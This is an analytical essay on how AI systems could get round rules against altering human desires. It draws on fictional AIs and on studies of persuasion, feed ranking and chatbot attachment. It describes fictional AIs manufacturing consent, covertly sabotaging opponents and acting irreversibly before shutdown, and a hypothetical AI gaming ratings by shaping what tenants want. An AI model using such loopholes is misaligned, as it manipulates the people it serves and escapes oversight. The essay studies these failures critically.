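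That excuse is weak because the AI made her five minutes earlier and claims it can predict every argument Stephen will make, so it could presumably have predicted her sentence too. The restriction on what the AI says didn't extend to the people it made. In the heroin example, the AI got around a similar limit by paying humans to administer the drug.

The AI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the precaution against arranging lives, since it has chosen everybody's planet, partner and diet. Yudkowsky offers no explanation, and one reader found it unrealistic that a list of 107 rules would contain nothing about breaking up marriages. Perhaps the precaution forbids planning a life in detail, and the AI has only set the starting conditions and left people to live from there. If so, the man who wrote it guarded against detailed control but left the AI free to arrange lives on a larger scale.

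Stephen asks whether the list includes his telling the AI not to do this. The maker deliberately left that out because he knew that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. The AI concedes that Stephen isn't mistaken in any real sense. It also knows exactly how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the consequences, but nobody programmed it to care about that.

The AI must die if 90 per cent of humanity asks for its death, and this precaution works as written. When Stephen makes the request, the figure is about 89.8 per cent, and the AI is gone within moments. In a population of six billion, the remaining 0.2 percentage points are 12 million people, so the requests must have been arriving very quickly.

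This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because it ends the AI but leaves everything the AI has done in place. The men are still on Mars, and only the AI could have taken them home. A reader proposed lowering the threshold to 70 or 50 per cent. That would have stopped the AI a little sooner, but still after it had moved everyone, because people don't demand an AI's death over something it hasn't yet done. Another reader suggested requiring the AI to put everything back before destroying itself. That addresses the problem more directly, although somebody would have to define "everything", and few people would want to be made old again.

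One reader asked why an AI with such foresight would do something that gets it killed. A reply in the same discussion treated the clause as a plain instruction to stop, with no penalty in the AI's scoring. On that reading, the AI gives up only the extra happiness it could have produced later. An AI that expects to last a few minutes also has good reason to prefer permanent changes that need no supervision, and nearly everything this one did fits that description.

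### The milder remedy that the ban rules out

The day before the story appeared, Yudkowsky published an essay on the same problem, *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009). In it he opposes "catgirls", his term for romantic partners with no consciousness. He thinks love between two conscious people may be the most complicated thing humans enjoy. If people turned to catgirls instead, he argues, human life would become simpler in a way they ought to fear.

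He accepts that there is a problem. Natural selection shaped men and women to reproduce, often with conflicting interests, and not to make each other happy. He says that graphs of how often men and women want sex would not match. He can easily imagine the sexes retreating to opposite sides of the galaxy with their artificial lovers, but he calls that running away from the problem.

He suggests a much smaller change. He would bet that a few psychological nudges to the behaviour or desires of both sexes could remove 90 per cent of the needless frustration for large parts of the population. People would still have the interest of loving someone who wasn't designed for them.

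The verthandi are conscious, so the story sets aside the essay's main objection to artificial partners and keeps the separation. It also takes place under a rule that forbids the essay's remedy. With Stephen and Helen as the example, and with one further option that a reader proposed, in which the AI finds better matches among existing people, the possibilities look like this:

| What the AI could do | Effect on the couple's desires | Under the ban on tampering | What happens to the couple |
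|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite both of them until each is perfectly content with the other | Complete change | Forbidden | Together, but hardly the same people |
| Nudge both of them slightly | Small change | Forbidden | Together, with fewer quarrels |
| Match each of them with another human who suits them better | None at first | Permitted | Apart |
| Make new partners for them and send them to separate worlds | None at first | Permitted | Apart for decades |

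The ban forbids all tampering with a mind, from a slight nudge to a complete rewriting. Most couples would probably choose the nudge over losing each other. But a designer who forbids all tampering to prevent a complete rewriting also rules out the nudge, and the AI must then choose among options that leave minds alone but may harm people far more.

This doesn't mean that the AI should have had more freedom. Its goal is to make people as happy as possible, and rewriting their desires thoroughly would presumably make them happier than nudging them would. Without the ban, Stephen might have woken up beside Helen, delighted with everything and unable to remember what used to annoy him. The ban did him some good, because he can still be horrified. But it also rules out the milder remedy for people who would have used it gently, or for an AI with a better goal. An exception for small changes would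 have the same problem as other exceptions, because an optimiser could make many small changes that add up to a large one.

The 90 per cent is a guess, which Yudkowsky presents as a bet without citing any study of what such nudges would do. When readers pressed him, he imagined men and women striking a bargain. Men would become better at reading women's minds, and in return the mismatch in sex drive would be resolved more by raising women's than by lowering men's. He said that whenever he thought about tampering with human nature, he tried to picture "soft and subtle changes", at least at first.

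One reader replied that these nudges are also known as "modifying your brain", and that Yudkowsky seemed to approve of it only when he liked the purpose. The criticism is fair, although he could answer that the size of a change matters as well as its purpose. Another reader asked what would happen to people who refused. Either they would benefit from everyone else's changes without contributing, or somebody would have to force them to change. Yudkowsky admits a related difficulty in the essay. He would like humanity to stay together, but he can't quite argue that his wish should bind a person who doesn't share it.

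### Readers who would accept this world

Many readers of the story thought its world, where nobody grows old and nobody can kill anyone, sounded good. One called it an epic improvement on the present. Another asked what was so bad about a few decades apart, and others pointed out that single people would benefit greatly from the arrangement.

Yudkowsky was surprised that readers defended the story's world. He wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and he suspected them of disagreeing just to be contrary. He asked whether the same readers would have attacked this world if he had called it a successful utopia.

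But Yudkowsky soon conceded that he would probably press a button that swapped the real world for the one in the story, because people are dying now and the swap would give them more time to build a better AI. He didn't think the outcome was probable or even attainable, though, since most programmers this foolish would get everybody killed. One reader proposed the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than the present and much worse than it could be, and Yudkowsky liked it. The story has kept this mixed reputation. A much later post, *my favorite depiction of utopia*, lists it among "utopian (or utopia-adjacent) worlds".

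Much of the defence applies to all of the AI's changes together. The AI could have ended old age and murder and left the marriages alone, so a reader who would accept the world for the sake of immortality hasn't thereby approved of replacing people's partners. One critic separated the new partners from the use of force. He accused Yudkowsky of cheating, because being trapped would turn almost anything into a dystopia, and thought everyone would have been better off if the new partners had simply arrived on an otherwise unchanged Earth. That may be too optimistic about Helen.

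A different defence bears directly on the ban. One reader asked what Stephen will think of all this in a year or a decade, if he will be deliriously happy in two weeks. Someone answered that he would think whatever a wirehead thinks. A wirehead is a person who gets happiness from a current through the brain's pleasure centres. Asked whether that was bad, another reader said it was bad for the mind that died to create the wirehead, though not for the wirehead himself.

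The comparison is harsh on Stephen, who would still have his memory and judgement. But it does identify a problem with relying on his later approval, which is that the AI chose the conditions under which he would come to approve, much as the landlord's AI could choose the conditions under which tenants fill in their ratings. If he were content in ten years, the plan would have worked, but he could still have been right to object.

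### What about friends?

The other main criticism, which a reader made some years later, was that the story itself seemed to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that nobody has any use for the other sex except romance. The reader said that even a five-year-old would ask about his friends who are girls. Yet the AI never addresses the point, and Stephen doesn't mention any women he works with or plays games against. The reader found this thoroughly unpleasant and thought it a common failing among technical men who believe they are too clever to be sexist.

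Others defended the story. They said that Stephen has had perhaps ten minutes, most of them spent in shock or grief, and that a longer list of the people he had lost would have weakened the scene. They also pointed out that the AI doesn't speak for the author and that its plan is supposed to be a failure.

That partly answers the charge of sexism, but it leaves a problem in the plot. The AI claims to be maximising happiness, and people get much of their happiness from parents, children and friends. One reader expected to still care about her father well into her fifties, and saw no reason why even a perfect partner would make her stop missing him. Stephen loses his daughter, Lisa, and an argument about what men and women want from each other doesn't explain why the AI should separate them.

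If the AI had counted those losses, it might have found that dividing humanity by sex was not the best plan even by its own measure. It could have separated Helen from Stephen by moving only her. The separate planets may therefore be a mistake in the story, or a mistake by the AI that Yudkowsky didn't point out. The precaution has a gap either way, because the ban on tampering would also have allowed a plan that took only Stephen's wife and left him his daughter and his friends.

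Yudkowsky wondered whether a companion story about Helen and her made-to-order partner would have led as many women to say that her world was perfectly fine. Helen never appears in the story he wrote, and the AI refuses to tell Stephen anything about the partners it has made for the women.

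## What do other fictional utopias show about getting round such a rule?

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" could not have altered Stephen's mind even if he had asked it to. In "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), a story by the pseudonymous Iceman, the AI may alter anyone who agrees.

A games company builds the AI to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The AI, which readers call CelestAI because it plays the cartoon's Princess Celestia, has the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". It soon invents a way to copy a human mind into the game, a process that destroys the body. Inside the game it knows everything about a person's mind and controls everything they encounter, so it can satisfy people there far better than it could through a screen. Hanna, who runs the company, foresaw some of the danger, so CelestAI may not coerce anyone into uploading.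 It needs a person's spoken or written consent to upload them, and again later to change what they want.

### How CelestAI gets people to agree

According to the *Friendship is Optimal* entry on TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopaedia, saying the right words counts as consent under the rule, whether or not the speaker is sober or understands what will happen.

So CelestAI looks for whatever will make each person say them. David is lonely, and CelestAI tells him that most attractive women chase a minority of bad boys and that people have lied to him about this all his life. David believes it, though the story doesn't settle whether it is true. Lars, who works for the company, thinks ponies are girly and cares about money and status. CelestAI gets him to one of its centres and serves him a virtual beer. The one beer makes him drunk, apparently because CelestAI has put alcohol straight into his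 blood. When Lars objects that manipulating events amounts to coercion, CelestAI replies that this isn't coercion by the definition in its programming.

Each upload also makes the next one easier to obtain. People with essential but unrewarding jobs leave for the game, so life gets worse for those who stay, and Lars complains that his money buys less and less. Many of the first to go were terminally ill, and a girl called Rachel went to escape an abusive mother, so they had strong reasons of their own. But someone who gives in years later is choosing between the game and a world that CelestAI has emptied.

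The rule also doesn't limit how often CelestAI may ask. Suppose a man is firmly against uploading and would agree on only one day in a hundred, when he is ill or has quarrelled with his wife. If CelestAI asks him every day for a year, and his daily moods are independent, the chance that he refuses every time is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6 per cent. He can change his mind after refusing but not after consenting, because his body no longer exists. One of the many sequels by other writers is titled *Always Say No*.

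Lars's second consent is more troubling than his first. Uploading already changes a mind somewhat, since new arrivals know how to move as ponies and find other ponies attractive. But Lars doesn't enjoy being a pony, and his first month is miserable. He then learns that CelestAI could have made him enjoy it, but that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. When he asks why it didn't lead him to want the change, CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did.

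CelestAI then changes Lars's brain at his request. The consent rule was meant to control this kind of direct preference modification, but CelestAI got his permission indirectly, by letting him be unhappy for a month. That gave him a meta-preference, a wish to have different wishes. If an inspector had asked Lars whether he truly wanted the change, he could have truthfully said yes.

Consent between people is informative partly because the person asking for it has limited ways to produce it. A surgeon can explain an operation and urge a patient to have it, but she can't control what happens to the patient in the month before. CelestAI can, so an observer learns little from a yes except that CelestAI wanted one. The rule still has some effect. The last man on Earth never agrees, and CelestAI lets him die as a human shortly before it dismantles the planet.

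*Friendship Is Optimal* has divided its readers, as "Failed Utopia #4-2" did. Gwern Branwen's essay *MLP* reports that they split fairly evenly between those who see a utopia and those who see a horrifying dystopia. It describes a typical reaction as being that the story's world would be hell but still better than the present one.

*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan-fiction site that hosts the story, gives reasons to doubt that real systems resemble CelestAI. It argues that GPT-style models predict the next word and contain nothing that generates plans and compares them against a goal, though the training process can still do that searching. It adds that GPT-4 can describe what people want well, unlike a crude AI in the story that was shown smiling people and drew a very stupid conclusion. This second point offers limited reassurance, because CelestAI's methods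 depend on understanding people well enough to know things a cruder AI would not, such as what a bad month would do to Lars.

### Opponents who keep their opinions and lose their jobs

An AI can also leave people's wants unchanged and make sure that the people who object no longer matter. Asimov describes this in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. According to a plot summary in Deseret News (2026), supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052 and have ended shortages, famine and unemployment. They obey the First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm.

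LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists small things that have started to go wrong: a canal in Mexico is two months behind schedule, mercury mines at Almadén are producing too little, and a hydroponics plant is laying people off. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks the Machines why, and they answer that "the matter admits of no explanation". Nobody can check their work independently because each generation of computers helped to build the next, according to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*.

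Byerley discovers that the troubles are connected to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. He suspects its members of sabotage, perhaps by ignoring the Machines' instructions, and wants to outlaw the Society and keep its members out of responsible posts.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him he has it the wrong way round. The Machines treat a manager's disobedience as data and correct for it. If a manager always makes a tenth less than he is told to, a Machine will ask for 100 tonnes to get 90. Disobedience therefore couldn't have caused the errors. The Machines are making them on purpose, and the losses fall on their opponents. The man who ran the hydroponics plant has to take a job in which he can do no harm, and the engineer in charge of the canal loses his post, but nobody goes hungry.

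Calvin explains that the First Law permits this because the Machines apply it to humanity as a whole. They believe that humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they accept a small harm to a few people to prevent a larger one. If the law only forbade injury, the Machines could have left their opponents alone. But it also forbids them to allow harm "through inaction", which gives them a reason to act against anyone they consider dangerous. In the other cases so far, an AI looked for a gap in its rules because of a separate goal, whereas here the motive comes from the rule itself.

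A ban on changing people's desires, even indirectly, would not stop the Machines, because the Society's members still dislike them as much as before. The landlord's AI would do something similar if it let the complainers' leases run out. Byerley's plan to outlaw the Society is harsher than what the Machines do, but its victims would have known who was acting against them and could have protested, whereas the engineer on the canal presumably thinks he had bad luck.

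Byerley is dismayed that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that humanity never had a say, because economic and social forces that nobody understood had always determined what happened to people. She thinks it's better that something now understands those forces.

### A community that raises people to want what it offers

The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner had already applied much the same argument to desires in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). It describes a rural community of about a thousand people, whose founder, T. E. Frazier, shows visitors round. The community's board of six Planners relies on arranging people's surroundings from birth, with no force and almost no punishment.

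Children learn self-control early. Small children get a lollipop coated in powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and may eat it later in the day only if they haven't licked it. Older children who come home hungry from a long walk must stand for five minutes in front of bowls of hot soup. Frazier believes that these small, carefully graded frustrations leave people almost free of envy and resentment.

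Frazier offers a nursery worker, Mrs Nash, as evidence. In a passage reprinted in LibreTexts' *Walden Two*, a visiting philosopher called Castle asks her whether children who miss an outing envy those who go. She doesn't understand the question, even after he explains the word. Frazier is delighted and calls her "a good example of the Walden Two product", although she was already twelve when the community began. She is also puzzled when the narrator tries to thank her. Her training seems to have removed gratitude as well as envy, and she can't miss either.

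Frazier explains that the Planners shape what people are inclined to do, so the members do as they like and feel free. *Time*, which describes him as Skinner's alter ego, quotes him admitting that he has had only one idea in his life, "the idea of having my own way".

In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), the philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of influence covert non-constraining control. A controller who constrains people makes them act against their will, by threatening them or locking a door. A non-constraining controller arranges matters in advance so that people want to do what he wants them to do. The control is covert if they don't know about it. Kane accepts that the people of Walden Two can do whatever they want, but objects that somebody else decided what they would want. He thinks free will in the fullest sense requires people to be at least partly the ultimate source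 of their own purposes.

Tests for coercion fail in Walden Two. An inspector would find that nobody had threatened Mrs Nash, that she could leave, and that she approved of the way she lived. These findings would normally show that she was free, but her upbringing was designed to produce them.

The control in Walden Two is only partly covert. Frazier describes his methods to strangers, and any member may examine the evidence behind a rule and take a complaint to the Planners. But members may not argue about the rules with the membership at large, and the training begins before children can understand an explanation of it. Openness might not change much anyway, because a man who learns why he likes his neighbours' music usually still likes it.

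### Skinner's defence

Skinner thought his critics were inconsistent. In a passage that opens the summary of *Behavior control and design* (2012), he says they can find only one thing wrong with Walden Two: "somebody 'planned it that way'". He argues that if they had come across a remote society with the same advantages that had developed by natural cultural evolution, they would have held it up as a model.

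This is a strong argument. Parents, schools and advertisers shape what children want whether or not anybody has a plan. Societies that nobody planned have left people wanting revenge, or wanting very little because they are poor. If a designed upbringing makes people kinder and more contented than an accidental one, it seems odd to prefer the accidental one. Skinner also held that a person who refuses to control others only leaves the control to someone else. A designer who forbade an AI every influence on desire would face the same difficulty, because no AI could deal with people and obey the rule.

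Kane and Skinner disagree about whether the people outside Walden Two have anything that Mrs Nash lacks. Skinner would say that causes beyond their control formed their desires too, so nobody is the ultimate source of anything. Kane agrees that this would follow if such causes settled everything, which is one reason he thinks free will requires that they don't. Someone between these positions could doubt Kane's theory and still think it matters how a desire arose, and whether it arose because it suited someone else.

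That last point is the best reply to Skinner. An accidental environment doesn't react when people start to want something inconvenient. If children in an ordinary village grow up quarrelsome, nothing is set up to correct them, but the Planners would notice and adjust the training. So a planner can make a particular desire far more dependable than accident can. Whether this is bad depends largely on what the planner selects for. Frazier says he selects for a happy and productive community, and the Planners have to live in it themselves. The landlord's AI would select for high ratings, and could get them by raising tenants' children to expect thin windows.

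### When nothing protects the mind

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) has no rule for its machines to get round. Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in a small town. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer a free trial and tell Underhill, who sells robots, that they have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* contrasts them with older fictional robots that turn on their makers, because the humanoids are dangerous in their eagerness to help and protect.

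The humanoids begin with people's surroundings. They forbid driving because it is dangerous, and the same reasoning rules out one activity after another. Early in the story Underhill whistles as he mends a screen door with a hammer and nails, the kind of pleasure the humanoids take away. They give people who remain unhappy a drug or a brain operation. Their inventor, an old man named Sledge, tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no idea that he ever made them. Underhill sees this and hastily assures them that he is perfectly happy.

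A ban on tampering with minds would have saved Sledge's memory, and Underhill would not have had to lie. The other stories make this benefit easy to overlook. But the ban would not have brought back the hammer or the car. The humanoids would still have had to handle Underhill's discontent, and they could have waited for a generation of children who had never held a hammer and saw no reason to want one.

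| Story | What is forbidden or required | Route taken | Gap in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendship Is Optimal" | No coercion; consent before uploading or altering anyone | Arrange a person's circumstances until they say yes | What the AI may do to obtain consent |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | No harm to humans, including through inaction | Ease opponents out of influential jobs | Whether losing influence counts as harm, and who decides |
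| *Walden Two* | No force and almost no punishment | Train children to want what the community provides | Who may choose what people grow up to want |
| "With Folded Hands" | Serve, obey and guard people from harm | Remove every risk, then drug or operate on the unhappy | Any protection for the mind |

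## Can relationships, information and incentives really change what people want?

The Planners in Skinner's *Walden Two* could shape people throughout childhood, and Yudkowsky and Iceman could decide that their fictional AIs' methods worked. Real people may be harder to influence. If new neighbours, filtered news and rent discounts hardly affected what tenants wanted, a landlord who had banned brain implants would have little left to worry about, because her AI's best remaining plan would be to fit the windows.

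These routes can cause trouble even if they are weaker than an implant, as long as they raise the score by more than ordinary help does, or by as much for less money. The effect can also be temporary. Tenants rate the building every month, so a change in what they want that lasted six weeks would be enough if the AI could repeat it.

Researchers have run many experiments on how relationships, information and incentives affect people, but most recorded what people did or how they felt, and few asked what people wanted. Asking is also difficult, because people often form a preference on the spot, partly from the wording of the question. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of research on how preferences form and count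 measurement among the influences.

Kanwal and Tran also sort preferences into layers, from passing urges, through practical goals and a person's sense of who they are, to values that last for much of a life. An evening in good company may stop a tenant from wanting quiet that night without changing how much he values peace. Most of the experiments below lasted a month or less, so they provide more evidence about the shallow layers than the deep ones.

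### Changing who people deal with

People decide how to treat others partly by watching how others treat them. They tend to be generous to generous neighbours, and to stop being generous when their neighbours take advantage of them. An AI that influences who meets whom can therefore change how people behave without mentioning their behaviour.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested this with programs far too simple to be optimisers. They placed people in online networks of 16, with an average of four or five neighbours each, and gave everyone a dollar. In each of 30 rounds, a player could either cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour so that each neighbour received 10, or keep the money. The group gains most if everyone cooperates, but in any single round each player does better by keeping the money. After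 each round, players saw what their neighbours had done, and some got a chance to make or break a link.

In some groups, each player was also linked to a bot, a program that took part like another player and always cooperated. After each round, the bot could offer the player an extra chance to change partners, which the player could decline.

| What the bots offered | Players cooperating at the start | Players cooperating at the end |
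|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bots in the group) | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A chance to make or break a link with a random player | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A chance to link to someone who cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link with someone who didn't cooperate | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The study covered 1,024 people in 64 groups, with eight groups in each of these conditions. When bots offered people the chance to drop bad partners, the final rate of cooperation was more than double that in groups without bots. Bots that set a good example by cooperating, but offered no change of partners, made no material difference, and neither did bots that copied their neighbour's last move.

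Cutting ties with people who don't cooperate makes cooperating cheaper. Suppose a player has five neighbours, three of whom cooperate. Cooperating costs her 25 cents a round, and she receives 30. If she drops the two who give nothing, cooperating costs her 15 cents and she still receives 30. Introducing people to cooperators, by contrast, let players who gave nothing attach themselves to generous ones, who then had more people to pay for. The groups with these introductions ended only about 5 points below the groups without bots, though they had started higher, so it is hard to say whether the introductions did harm or just failed to stop the usual decline.

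Shirado and Christakis then tried a single bot with five links. It offered people the chance to drop neighbours who didn't cooperate, and once all of someone's neighbours were cooperating, it offered to introduce that person to more cooperators. Cooperation improved again. By the later rounds the bot was making introductions more than half the time, although introductions alone had gone badly in the earlier groups. The researchers had worked out this timing from their first experiment, but an AI that could run its own trials might work it out without their help.

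The experiment recorded only what players did, in sessions of about 24 minutes, so it doesn't show that anybody's wants changed. A player who had always wanted to cooperate with people who cooperate would behave differently in a more cooperative group and still want the same thing. Whether wants or only behaviour changed matters a good deal to the player, but it matters less for an AI whose score depends on behaviour, because the score rises either way.

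The bots' effect persisted in further groups where the researchers told players which neighbours were bots and which offers to cut links came from them. The players may have been glad of the offers, since cutting off a freeloader saves money.

### When the new companion is an AI

An AI might change what someone wants by forming its own relationship with them, without introducing them to anyone new. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial of this so far, because they asked people directly what they wanted. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes how 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings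 and claimed experiences of their own, while the coldest were formal and distant.

People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions became more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, they reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who had the distant versions. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. This second result is as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring a new want.

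Over the same month they enjoyed the conversations less. At the first session people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Following research on addiction, Kirk and colleagues distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This was more common with the relationship-seeking versions, with about one extra case for every 23 people who used them.

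The effects on attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell off when the chatbot became too eager. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat below that peak. They measured future wishes at the end of the month, so the trial doesn't show how long those wishes lasted. People in a parallel trial who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

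The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection, so these results don't show that people lost interest in each other. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial's 183 participants showed no overall change in loneliness or in their human relationships, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect, but it is some evidence against the idea that companion apps are irresistible.

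Flattery may do more than warmth to change how people see their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults either to use no AI or to discuss personal dilemmas with one 12 times over three weeks. The AI agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on their group. People are normally much more inclined to take such problems to friends and family than to a machine, but this gap was 0.37 points narrower on a 7-point scale in the agreeable AI group than in the neutral one. The agreeable AI group was also less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

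Their inclination changed, but they didn't spend any less time with other people. The bot experiment, by contrast, found a change in behaviour but gave no evidence about wants. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI made feeling understood so easy that it raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Their data fit that account, since people in the agreeable group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. An AI that can raise what people expect of their friends could presumably also do the reverse, as in the landlord's case, and lower what they expect of their windows.

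A trial that took AI assistants away suggests that ordinary chatbot use also affects whom people turn to. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and reported seeing more people in person. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some now took their questions to friends and colleagues. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended, at least among the 442 people who answered the later survey.

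Zhao and colleagues asked about feelings and activities, so they can't say whether anyone came to want company more. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. Still, nobody had designed ChatGPT to keep its users away from their friends, so if it did, that was a by-product of answering questions.

### Deciding what people read

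People want things partly because of what they believe about them. A tenant who thinks every other building in town is noisier will be less keen to move. Tone can matter too. Someone who reads only angry complaints about a group may come to like it less without learning any new facts. An AI that chooses the order in which people see things can use either effect without lying or deleting anything.

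Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried this on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. Participants browsed as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts further down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others', while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

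Afterwards the participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters, from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points cooler than theirs. These differences are small, and their margins of error came close to including zero. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that they equal about three years of change at the rate Americans have been growing colder towards the other party.

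The study measured liking, which counts as a preference under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition, but not which policies or candidates people wanted. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect on liking lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but had disappeared by the final survey.

Hardly any participants detected the change to their feed. About three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that users basically couldn't notice the reordering. The extension didn't remove any posts, and users had no way to compare their feed with the one they would otherwise have seen.

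In the experiment, showing people more or less hostility did not measurably change how often they visited the platform or how often they shared or liked posts. This is somewhat reassuring, because neither change would have done much to help a recommender optimized only for engagement, at least within a week.

A longer experiment on the same platform helps show whether such effects last. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's ranking algorithm on for some users who had been reading posts in order of time, and off for some who had been using it. The sample was 4,965 active American users in 2023, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. After seven weeks, those newly exposed to the algorithm had moved to the right on current issues. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers,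 puts the shift at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions (PsyPost, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

Switching the algorithm off didn't produce a comparable shift back. While it was on, it had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Their feeds were now filled by their own choices of whom to follow, so much of the algorithm's influence remained. If a landlord caught her AI filtering her tenants' news and shut it down, its influence on the tenants might also persist.

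People's opinions on current issues changed, but the researchers found no effect on their deeper political identity, measured by which party they said they belonged to. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. They may also be resistant to change, and we can't tell which from this study.

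### Arguing with people one at a time

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who were good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

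The AIs moved people by roughly 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. The figure for elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, was 8.3. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, they narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

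The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unrestricted one made about 37. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well.

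The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. So a tenant talking to a persuasive AI would know that it was arguing with him but might not know when it was misleading him. A ban on lying would help with that, but it wouldn't stop an AI from choosing 37 true claims in favour of the courtyard and leaving out the ones against.

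This study comes closer to wants than the feed experiments do, because supporting a policy means wanting something to happen. Of the people who at first opposed their proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI. Another experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the comparison group, while professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence.

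Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on donations. But these results followed a single conversation, and an AI that people talk to every day could try to persuade them repeatedly. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

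### Fines, habits and missing options

A tenant who sits in the courtyard only for the rent discount may still come to like it, because what people do can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran describe many experiments in which people who had to choose between two things later valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. A discount might therefore win over a tenant who had never given the courtyard much thought, but not one who hates noise.

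In his essay *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argued more broadly that markets, workplaces and other economic institutions help to form people's wants, which economists usually treat as given. He argued that institutions do this by affecting how people understand a situation, which habits are rewarded and whom people learn from. He cited the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people with more freedom to direct their own work came to value independence more in the rest of their lives, including in how they brought up their children. Independent-minded people may also seek out such jobs, so Kohn followed some of the same men for ten years to separate the two effects. This kind of evidence concerns deeper preferences than the evidence from a week on X, but it is much harder to be sure of the cause.

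The best-known experiment on incentives whose effects last after they are removed concerns parents who collected their children late. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four carried on as before.

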